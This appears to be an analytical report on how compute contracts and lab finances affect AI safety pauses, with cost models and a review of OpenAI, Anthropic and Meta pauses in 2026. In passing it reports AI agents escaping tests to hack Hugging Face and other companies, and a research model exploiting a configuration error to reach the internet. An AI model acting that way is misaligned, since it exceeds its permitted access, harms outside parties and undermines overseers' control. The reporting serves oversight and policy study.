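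EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026) gives the size of the October fall in CoreWeave's share price, which had different causes. Investors were worried about the company's debt and a possible drop in AI spending, according to Hindustan Times' *CoreWeave stock crashes 15%, falls further*. The research firm Gartner had also forecast that more than 80% of specialist AI clouds could lose their independence by 2030. CoreWeave responded that investors were confusing it with weaker competitors. The "AI slowdown fears" in the headlines were about weak demand, so the fall shouldn't count as a reaction to safety pauses.

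SiliconANGLE's *Oracle’s AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (2026) reports that Oracle's shares fell in June even though its profits and revenue beat expectations. Investors can therefore also punish a supplier for expanding too fast. If enough did, suppliers would have a reason to welcome a slower pace.

The December fall followed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, almost 20% below its target for the quarter and little changed from two months earlier. *CoreWeave Aktie vorbörslich* (2026) says the newspaper attributed the shortfall to a weak start for GPT-6.2 and stronger competition, including from Anthropic. Axios had reported a figure of about $70 billion in September. The two reports may measure revenue differently, but if $50 billion is right, OpenAI's autumn recovery was weaker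 than it seemed, and its cloud contracts come to more than 14 times its annualised revenue instead of about 10.

Suppliers' shares fell within hours of this report. A release delay that caused OpenAI to miss a revenue target could have the same effect, whatever the reason for the delay.

### How the pressure could reach a lab

Suppliers can put pressure on a lab through their contracts. They can demand the minimum payments, and Anthropic's notes to Broadcom become more expensive if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. But a supplier might be reluctant to enforce these terms fully. If Oracle drove OpenAI into bankruptcy, Oracle would have to compete with other creditors for whatever was left and find new users for several gigawatts of data centres. This dependence gives OpenAI some bargaining power, and Oracle might prefer to wait for its money. CoreWeave's lenders may give it less freedom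 to wait.

A supplier can also refuse to build more unless the lab pays earlier. Oracle has already moved toward earlier payment, receiving $4.6 billion in large advance payments in the year to May 2026 after none in the previous two years. ServerNews reports that the vast majority of Oracle's latest contracts involve prepayment, customers supplying their own hardware, or similar arrangements. Oracle presents these arrangements as a way to grow without raising more capital, and doesn't connect them with safety pauses.

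Prepayment could make a lab more or less willing to pause. A lab that prepays needs cash sooner, so it has to impress investors sooner and may release models faster to do so. But once it has paid, it has no bill for that capacity during a pause and is less likely to go bankrupt while it waits. A lab with plenty of savings might find it easier to pause under a prepaid contract than under a take-or-pay one.

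Falling share prices affect labs less directly. They make it more expensive for suppliers to raise money, and suppliers may pass that cost on to labs or build less. Falling prices may also make investors less willing to fund the labs. *CoreWeave Aktie* cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its valuation, and expected to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. A lab in that position has good reason to worry about how investors would react to a pause, but the report doesn't say that OpenAI changed any safety decision because of its finances.

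A supplier's executives could also tell a lab's leaders that a pause would hurt the supplier. Several suppliers own shares in the labs and speak to them often, and such a conversation would be private. This pressure is plausible because the suppliers have so much to lose, but for now it is only inferred from their interests.

### Pressure on governments

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a government "backstop", or guarantee, could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. Later that day she said OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, and that if one leading lab failed, others would take its place. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, although it had discussed loan guarantees for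 chip factories.

OpenAI had also asked the government in October 2025 to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. This is documented lobbying for financial help, but it wasn't a request to avoid a safety pause.

A guarantee would protect lenders if a pause left a lab unable to pay, but it would also give the government a financial reason not to order a pause. If the government guaranteed $50 billion of data-centre loans and then stopped the labs from selling their models, taxpayers might have to cover the losses. A government without guarantees could still worry about the stock market. Nasdaq futures fell more than 2% and South Korea's main share index fell 5% around the time of the December report about OpenAI, though investors were also expecting higher interest rates.

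Suppliers also have an interest in how governments regulate AI. Oracle's annual report names limits on data-centre construction and restrictions on computing resources among the risks to its business. Oracle would have reason to lobby against rules that reduced demand for its data centres, but a list of risks isn't evidence that it has done so.

Sacks's argument that other labs would replace a failed one applies only if those labs are free to grow. If OpenAI alone failed, Anthropic or Google might rent the machines it left behind, and Oracle's lenders might recover much of their money. If the government paused training and sales at all the leading labs, no other lab could take over the machines, and suppliers and lenders would have a much stronger reason to ask for public money or an early end to the pause.

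## What a pause would cost a lab with fixed bills

A pause does suppliers no immediate harm if the lab can keep paying them. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic held enough cash to pay its bills for about 16 months without any revenue. With the money from its November share sales, it could have paid them for about two years. Most pauses would cost a lab much less than losing all revenue, because a lab that stops training stronger models can keep selling its existing ones.

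### Four kinds of pause

In a training pause, a lab stops developing stronger models but keeps selling its existing ones. In a release delay, it holds back a finished model. In a withdrawal, it takes a model off sale. In a full stop, it ends both training and sales. Under a take-or-pay contract, the lab owes the same minimum bill in all four cases, so the cost of each depends on how much revenue the lab loses and whether it finds another use for the machines.

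| Pause | Compute that loses its purpose | Where the compute could go | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Machines for training and experiments | Customers or safety research | Continues, then weakens as the models age |
| Release delay | Machines reserved for the new model's customers | Customers of older models, or more testing | New sales come late, and some customers may leave |
| Withdrawal | Machines that served the model | An older model, or work on the fault | Falls at once, unless customers accept a replacement |
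| Full stop | Nearly all of it | Safety research only | Stops |

A training pause could free a lot of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though these included serving free users and the company's own use of Claude. OpenAI put about half of its 2025 compute spending into research and development, according to an estimate that Gan cites.

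A training pause slows capability research but may cost a lab little revenue at first. The loss comes later, when the lab has no new model to sell. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* points out that a lab which stops only deployment can still learn from training how to build stronger models, so a release delay costs revenue without slowing the research.

Withdrawing its newest models could be expensive for Anthropic because more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. If it withdrew all of them and half of the affected spending moved to its older models, its revenue would fall by about 40%. Withdrawing a single model would normally cost less, but a fault in a lab's training methods could affect several at once.

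### How long Anthropic's money would last

At the end of September 2026 Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and it owed $69.8 billion for compute over the following twelve months. The table shows how long the money would have lasted if a pause had begun on 1 October, using this calculation:

> cash used in a year = compute payments + other cash costs − revenue

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $67.8 billion a year. Its other cash costs were about $18 billion a year, excluding share-based pay and similar items. Its compute payments rise in October 2027, to an average of about $116 billion a year through the end of 2030.

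| Revenue during the pause | Cash used in the first year | How long $131.8 billion lasts | How long it lasts with the share sales ($237 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | $20 billion | 32 months | 51 months |
| Falls by a quarter | $37 billion | 26 months | 41 months |
| Stops | $88 billion | 16 months | 25 months |

Even with no revenue, Anthropic would get through the first year. The second year would be much harder because the compute payments would be about two-thirds higher.

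The calculation leaves out several things that could shorten these periods. Anthropic may buy short-term compute beyond what it has contracted for. It might have to refund customers or pay severance, and some suppliers would hold back funding that depends on its taking more capacity. If all its other costs in the third quarter had been paid in cash, the $131.8 billion would run out one to five months sooner. Lenders and suppliers might also act well before the cash ran out.

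The estimate also omits two ways Anthropic could use less cash. It could postpone some rent by issuing notes to Broadcom. It could also leave the SpaceX agreements, which would save up to $37 billion a year until some time in 2029. If revenue stayed flat, leaving them would reduce its cash use after the first year from about $66 billion a year to about $29 billion.

### A few weeks or a year without growth

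A full stop of six weeks would cost Anthropic about $7.8 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, or 6% of the cash it held in September. The company would hardly be weaker if customers came back afterwards. Pausing only training for six weeks might not reduce its sales.

Losing a year of growth is far more expensive, even if the lab never stops selling. Suppose Anthropic plans to raise its revenue by 27% a quarter, which would bring in about $127 billion over a year, 55% of which would cover that year's compute bill. Suppose its revenue instead stays flat for a year before the planned growth begins.

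- In the first year, 55% of revenue falls about $32 billion short of the compute bill.
- In the second year, revenue reaches $127 billion and pays $70 billion of a bill of about $116 billion, leaving a gap of $46 billion.

The two gaps total about $79 billion, ten times the revenue lost in the six-week full stop. If Anthropic had kept to its plan, it would have started the second year with quarterly revenue of $44 billion instead of $17 billion. Its contracts are based on that kind of growth, so the bill goes up even if revenue doesn't grow that fast.

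Even a short pause could slow a lab's growth for a long time if customers moved to a rival and stayed there. The risk is greatest for a lab that pauses alone. It is probably greater when a lab withdraws a model than when it pauses training, which customers might not notice for months.

### Can the freed machines earn money?

A training pause could even improve a lab's finances for a while. Anthropic, for example, could let some of its expensive short-term compute contracts lapse and move the work running on them to machines it had been using for training, if those machines were suitable.

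The lab could also serve more customers. Moving another 10% of its compute to paying customers would increase the compute serving them by more than a third, based on its spending in the first half of the year. If customers were already waiting at current prices, most of the extra revenue would be available to pay suppliers.

The gain would be much smaller if Anthropic had to cut prices to fill the machines. Gan cites estimates that a 1% price cut raises the amount of AI output customers buy by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. If the response were 1.1%, a lab would have to cut prices by about 47% to double the amount it sold, and its revenue would rise by only 6.5%. Customers may respond more strongly once they have had time to find new uses.

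A training pause therefore costs a lab least when compute is scarce, as it was in 2026. In a slump, the same pause would leave the lab paying for machines that neither its researchers nor its customers could use, at a time when it could least afford them.

### Pauses that keep the machines in use

Some proposals for slowing AI would let labs keep earning money from their compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains four options for US regulation. The forecasting group published them in August 2026, a week after more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs had asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The options are:

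- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by requiring labs to spend all their compute on serving outside customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research
- a ban on using recent models for AI research, for example any that finished training less than nine months earlier
- a limit on the risk each lab may create, such as a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors

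The group would start with the pause, the simplest option, then use either the minimum shares or the ban on recent models as it worked towards the risk limit.

The first option is a training pause in which the lab has to leave idle any compute it doesn't need to serve customers. In the simplest version, even safety research would have to stop, because regulators would find it hard to tell from capability research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that labs might generate training data for later use and could still make their existing models more efficient to run. Efficiency gains would help a lab with large bills by letting it serve more customers with the same machines.

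Paying customers and free users together accounted for at most 34% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to roughly double to meet the 70% minimum. If they wanted only 50%, a fifth of the compute would sit idle, at a cost of about $14 billion of the $69.8 billion annual bill.

The 25% minimum for safety research would cost about $17 billion a year and earn nothing directly. Gan reports that Anthropic estimated, using rough labels, that safety took about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. That is probably no more than about 4% of all its compute, so meeting the minimum would require roughly a sixfold increase.

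The AI Futures Project would start with a lower minimum, perhaps 5%, and raise it once the rules worked. Labs would have to publish the results and most of the code from this research. A lab that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would then pay for the compute while its rivals shared the benefit. Labs could use the remaining 5% of compute for capability research.

Banning recent models from AI research would cost a lab money by delaying its new models, though it wouldn't directly stop the lab from selling anything or using its machines. The risk limit is the hardest to budget for, because the lab couldn't know in advance how much revenue it would lose. For example, an assessor who found that a model was trying to shape its successor to its own goals might want the lab to stop using that model.

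An international pause could be much more expensive if governments hadn't prepared for it. The AI Futures Project warns that each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a time, because inspectors would have no quicker way to check that nobody was training models. This would stop nearly all of the labs' work.

### How a lab could slow down and still use its compute

The economist Li Gan has built two models of how a lab could divide its compute while it slows down. Both start from the same scenario as Gan's model of racing labs, in which development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans lose control of AI. In these two models, a single lab puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

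*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends partly on whether customers can use the half of the compute that becomes free when capability research is finished. If they can, slowing the research makes them wait for that compute, so taking some compute from them now does less harm. If they can't, they lose less by waiting, and capability research should give up some compute too.

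Gan compares the two cases under the same limit on how much service customers lose. If customers can use all the freed compute, the best fixed split is 50% for capability research, 14.8% for safety and 35.2% for customers, and the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If they can't use all of it, the best split is about 41% for capability research, 14% for safety and 45% for customers, and the risk falls to 55%.

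The result also depends on the share of compute the lab already gives to research. Above 64%, slowing research is the better choice even if customers could use all the compute it frees. Gan concludes from Anthropic's 73% that its extra safety compute should come from capability research, but the true research share could be below 64% because not all of the 73% is research. Taking the compute from research also keeps customers paying, which gives a lab with fixed bills another reason to do it. Gan's model leaves this out because it measures the value of services to customers, not the lab's revenue.

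Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how growing compute could make a late start cheaper. Compute in this model doubles every six months, so a lab that waits a year has four times as much. It can then repeat the research it had planned with one-eighth of its compute instead of half:

> research share after waiting = 50% ÷ growth in compute = 50% ÷ 4 = 12.5%

The lab reaches every milestone exactly a year late and has 87.5% of its compute left for safety research and customers. The table compares four ways to use that compute.

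| Plan | Share of compute for customers | Risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 45% | 75% |
| Only safety research for a year, then all spare compute to safety | None for 30 months | 2% |
| Only safety research for 7.5 months, then 21% for capability research and 40% for safety | None for 7.5 months, then 39% | 8% |
| Training pause of a year in which safety research gets the freed compute | 45% during the pause, then 82.5% | 15% |

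The plan with the lowest risk would bankrupt a lab like Anthropic. It would stop sales for 30 months, and Anthropic could last only about 25 months without revenue, even with the money from its share sales. Anthropic could afford the plan with 7.5 months of safety research, which would use about $55 billion of its cash before sales resumed. The year-long training pause lets the lab keep selling throughout, but it exceeds the monthly risk limit that Gan uses as a test. Fixed bills could influence whether a lab pauses and which kind of pause it chooses.

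Under the plan with 7.5 months of safety research, a small long-run loss can still be a serious problem. Customers lose only 4.1% of the value they would have received over five years, because most of that value comes late, when compute is far more plentiful. But they lose about half of the value they would have received in the first two years, when suppliers still expect to be paid.

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan cites other risk estimates of 5% to 25%, far below the 75% used here. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. The split of compute at full speed is also assumed.

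The growth rate matters most for the late start. Anthropic's compute spending rose fourfold in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its contracted payments rise by only about two-thirds after the first year. If its compute grew only that fast, a lab that waited a year would need 30% of its compute to repeat the research, rather than 12.5%. Newer chips do more work per dollar and Anthropic may order more, so the real figure is probably between the two.

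### Chips that keep arriving during a pause

The growth in compute that shortens the delay from a pause could also make research dangerously fast once it resumes. Suppose the lab in Gan's model pauses for a year and then puts half of its compute back into capability research. It now has four times as much compute as before, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so it resumes at twice the speed. Under Gan's equations, it finishes about 23 months after the pause begins, instead of 18 months without a pause. The pause delays the result by only about five months, and the lab makes 18 months of progress in 11.

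People who worry about compute building up during a pause call it an overhang. The AI Futures Project calls compute that isn't advancing AI during a long international agreement "dry tinder", because it could allow very fast progress if the agreement collapsed. Take-or-pay contracts add to the problem, since a lab usually can't refuse the new machines and has already agreed to pay for them.

It is less clear how much extra danger the faster progress would bring. In Gan's model, part of the danger grows with the time spent at each level of capability, so moving quickly through the later levels reduces that part. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, even if the lab learns nothing about safety. A year's pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the lab then spends that year with a more dangerous AI model.

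This result depends on the assumption that each gain in capability is equally dangerous however fast it comes. Gan acknowledges that a faster return could add risk if hurrying makes each step more dangerous. That seems likely, since a lab that moves twice as fast has half as long to notice that something is wrong.

AI Impacts argues that people often overstate the risk of overhang, in which a pause leads to faster progress later. This happens only if the limit ends suddenly or labs evade it, and if labs can then catch up with where they would have been. Full catch-up is unlikely, because labs learn from each training run how to do the next one, and new models bring in revenue, data and staff that speed up later work. The post dates from the GPT-4 era, before AI did much of the labs' research, so it may underestimate how fast a lab could now catch up. Its main practical suggestion, to raise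 a limit on training gradually instead of ending it on a fixed date, still applies.

A lab could also prevent the burst by restarting with a smaller share of its compute in research. With one-eighth in research, the lab in Gan's model would finish at month 30, a year late, and could sell most of the rest to customers. It would need customers for that compute, or enough money to pay for idle machines. A lab with neither would be tempted to put the machines back into capability research.

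Accumulating compute also makes a shared pause harder to police. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have both stopped capability research, with one six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. It needs 8.6 months if it restarts after a year and 5.7 months if it restarts after two, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a restart would therefore catch it in time at the start of the pause, but not a year later.

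In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, that happens after about 11 months. These times are only illustrations, because the values the countries place on winning and on avoiding a catastrophe are invented. The model also doesn't include contracts between labs and suppliers, but two labs that agreed to pause would have a similar problem if their suppliers kept delivering chips, because each would have less and less time to respond if the other resumed training.

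## What the labs did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for safety reasons in 2026, while owing hundreds of billions of dollars for compute. Anthropic's pause, the longest so far, has delayed the start of its next model by at least six weeks. Both companies kept selling their existing models throughout.

### The pauses and what the labs owed

The table lists the year's main safety pauses. The last column gives each lab's commitments at about that time, most of which fall due over many years.

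| When | Pause | Length | Stated reason | What continued | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: release delay (Mythos) | About four months | The model's hacking ability | Sales and releases of other models | Minimum purchases rose from about $55 billion to $265.6 billion |
| Summer | Anthropic: pause in higher-risk training | Several weeks | Models had entered outside systems during tests | Other training, and sales | $265.6 billion in minimum purchases, plus $321.4 billion in leases not yet started |
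| August | OpenAI: training pause for models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller training runs, other research, products | About $725 billion in cloud contracts |
| August | OpenAI: training pause for its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Same | Same | Same |
| By mid-September | Meta: release delay (Muse) | Not published | Safety and security | Its advertising business | Mostly its own data centres |
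| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training pause for its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained internet access | Sales of existing models | About $725 billion in cloud contracts |
| Late September | OpenAI: release delay (GPT-6.1 Astra) | Version shelved | Unauthorised behaviour | Sales of existing models | Same |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic: training pause before its next model | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | Sales of existing models | $900.9 billion |
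| November | Anthropic: release delay for some new models | No end date | Safeguards need to catch up | Sales of existing models | Same |

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety, and that work on customer products continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) on models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August.

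OpenAI was also worried about Astra, the model it later sold as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was slowing the release.

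According to Forlini, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level until it had worked out further safeguards. OpenAI only partly kept this promise. It continued Astra training that met its new security rules and began releasing the model in early September, less than four weeks after the warning.

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no dollar figure. Experts told *Fortune* that investigating the hack probably used $4–15 million of compute, which is trivial for a company of its size. Monitoring is a larger, ongoing cost, since it takes about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. Deutscher suggests in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs* (2026) that this could eventually lead OpenAI to raise its prices. A lab with long contracts can take the compute for monitoring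 from capacity it has already bought, but it then gives up some research or sales.

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, the company had AI agents attack its research systems and fixed the flaws they found.

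The public learned about the restart three weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day before that announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

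OpenAI paused training mostly to repair its research systems, which could not contain its models. Continuing without the repairs would have risked more break-ins and perhaps lawsuits. A company can have good commercial reasons to make such repairs, so these pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop training a model for becoming too capable.

The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI had a finished product it could have sold. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2, by the end of November, so customers probably waited at most two months for a newer version.

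### Meta and Google

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the wider industry did not need to slow down. Meta can pay for its data centres from advertising, so the delay fits the idea that a company with income from outside AI can more easily postpone a release.

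Google fits that idea less well. KTVU's timeline includes Google's September disclosure that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, and it doesn't seem to have announced a training pause in response, although it can afford one more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to Mythos, its most capable model at hacking. Dario Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic released a safer version in June, and its head of product management told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

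Anthropic was signing very large compute contracts while it held back Mythos, its strongest model. Its revenue still more than doubled in the second quarter. But Anthropic was short of compute at the time, so it might not have been able to offer Mythos widely anyway.

Four Anthropic models accessed real companies' systems without permission during a misconfigured test. The Indian Express (2026) reports that the company then suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training.

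The October prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had "recently" delayed a new frontier model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, "for more than a month". The company wanted to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from theft. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the next model's pretraining would start in January instead of November. This is almost certainly the same delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it.

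Anthropic is using the pause partly to reassign staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) adds that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Neither article covers what Anthropic is doing with the machines it would have used for pretraining. It could probably use them to serve customers, who wanted more compute than it had.

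Amodei considers a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in late 2025.

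Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. It quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". The pause must be recent or cover only some models, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Tech Trenches is sceptical about the training delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. The blog still accepts that the company postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Outsiders therefore have good reason to believe there was a delay, but they can't verify its length.

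### Anthropic's promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more powerful. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

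The policy change is the clearest evidence that Anthropic became more reluctant to promise a pause, but compute bills were probably not the main cause. Anthropic signed its largest cloud contracts in April and May, after the change. It may already have been negotiating them in February, but the policy's new condition concerns Anthropic's lead over competitors, not its ability to pay.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a July commentary, examined who or what could make Anthropic delay a training run. It ruled out the scaling policy, customers, compute suppliers and public shareholders, which left the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the trust looked like a good body for governance but not for safety, and that the founders and employees together could overrule it. For now, the decision to pause rests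 mainly with the founders.

In September, Amodei argued that the industry had to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

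Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that a coordinated approach would give labs time for safety work without losing them their commercial advantage.

thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let in the evaluators but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. The filing's own words are less absolute. It warns investors that its safeguards "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't accept such limits, as Yeni Şafak quotes it, and that they could cost revenue. But it also discloses a delay that Anthropic had chosen without waiting for its rivals. The company seems willing to slow down alone for weeks, but it has promised nothing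 longer.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei went a little further, saying that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build stronger ones. Safety research is exempt. This is a milder version of the AI Futures Project's proposal to ban the use of recent models for such work, which gave nine months as an example. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before any lab uses a significantly more powerful model in this way.

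Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits and he believes it can be safe. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be safe or how Anthropic would find out if it was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country and company. If he would, competition is his main obstacle to pausing. If he wouldn't, an agreement with rivals would not be enough to make Anthropic stop.

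### Did the bills affect these decisions?

No lab, supplier or employee appears to have said publicly whether compute bills shortened or prevented a pause. When OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed the downsides of slowing down, they have mainly cited lost time, revenue and competitive position. Anthropic has warned investors that safety measures could reduce its revenue, which implies that they could also make the bills harder to pay. But that warning is about the future and doesn't show that the bills influenced any decision in 2026.

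UNN comes closest to making the connection. It says Anthropic waits 14 days, rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends, because investors want new models quickly. That is the outlet's interpretation, and fear of rivals explains the shorter wait at least as well. Amodei is asking for a law that would impose the longer wait on Anthropic too, and he would have good reason not to if the company's bills made that wait unaffordable.

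That argument has limits, because the proposed wait would restrict the use of new models in research but let labs keep selling them. Asking for a law also doesn't restrict a lab until Congress passes it. If Amodei supported a rule that stopped sales for 60 days, that would be much stronger evidence that the compute bills don't worry him.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day its training delay was announced. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, the reaction gives Anthropic's leaders no reason to think that a six-week training pause would make it harder to raise money.

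Customers who break Anthropic's rules create a more direct conflict between safety and revenue. The Indian Express reports that 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies or commercial terms. That is about $1.7–2.3 billion. Anthropic continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them. Some of these violations probably had nothing to do with safety, and investigations take time even when a company doesn't urgently need revenue. But stricter enforcement would reduce revenue immediately, whereas pausing training normally wouldn't.

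### How hard a test were these pauses?

OpenAI stopped twice within two months while its compute contracts came to about ten times its annualised revenue, and Anthropic delayed its next model when its commitments were about 13 times its annualised revenue. These pauses count against the strongest version of the worry about compute bills, which is that a lab with take-or-pay contracts can't afford to stop at all.

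But the labs paused under easy conditions. Demand for compute was high, so they could use many of the machines elsewhere, and they still had their existing models to sell. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose by 70% in the third quarter, which included its August pause and most of its September one. The pauses were also too short to delay new models by much.

In autumn 2026, OpenAI's revenue reportedly stalled for two months and missed its target, just after the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported causes were competition and GPT-6.2's weak start, and nobody has published an estimate of how much revenue OpenAI lost by shelving Astra. If shelving Astra contributed to the shortfall, this was the closest any lab came in 2026 to losing significant revenue through a safety pause. OpenAI's next decision about whether to release a finished but risky model will be more informative than this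 one, because the company will make it knowing that its sales have disappointed.

Public records also leave out pauses that lab leaders rejected. If a safety team asks for a three-month delay and leaders allow two weeks because they need the revenue, the public sees only a voluntary two-week pause. The 2026 record shows that short pauses were possible, but it can't show how often leaders rejected longer ones, or why.

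Anthropic says it will extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It has more than enough cash to cover the roughly $8 billion it would owe for compute during another six weeks, assuming its payments are spread evenly over the year. If it starts pretraining in January with its safety goals unmet, pressure from rivals is a more likely reason than its compute bills.

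## Would a government-ordered pause excuse payment?

A government could order a much longer pause than any lab chose in 2026. A lab under such an order would probably still have to pay for most of its compute. US courts rarely excuse a duty to pay money, and a ban on using the machines wouldn't prevent the lab from paying for them. The lab would be more likely to be excused if the order shut down its supplier instead, because a cloud customer often doesn't have to pay for a service the supplier can't provide.

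A court would look first at the contract. It would turn to general contract law only for questions that the contract leaves open.

### What the contracts provide

Many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which excuses or suspends performance when listed events outside a party's control prevent it. New York courts read these clauses narrowly. The leading case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc.* (1987). A company had leased an empty supermarket as a roller-skating rink and promised to carry $1 million of liability insurance. When its policy expired in January 1986, during a shortage of such insurance, the most coverage it could find was $500,000.

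The lease excused failures caused by events such as labour disputes, restrictive laws, war and "other similar causes". The court still ruled for the landlord, holding that a force majeure clause ordinarily covers only events it specifically names, and that general words at the end of a list cover only events of the same kind.

A lab would therefore want a clause that names government action. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, which is under New York law, has a clause that lists "government actions or restrictions", but it doesn't excuse either company's payment obligations. If a regulator banned OpenAI from training models, the ban might excuse OpenAI from some of its other duties, but not from paying its fees.

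OpenAI owes nothing while such an event stops CoreWeave from providing the service, and can end the affected order and recover any unused prepayments after 30 consecutive days. The event must be beyond the reasonable control of the company that can't perform, hard to get around and not due to that company's negligence. That company must notify the other within 24 hours.

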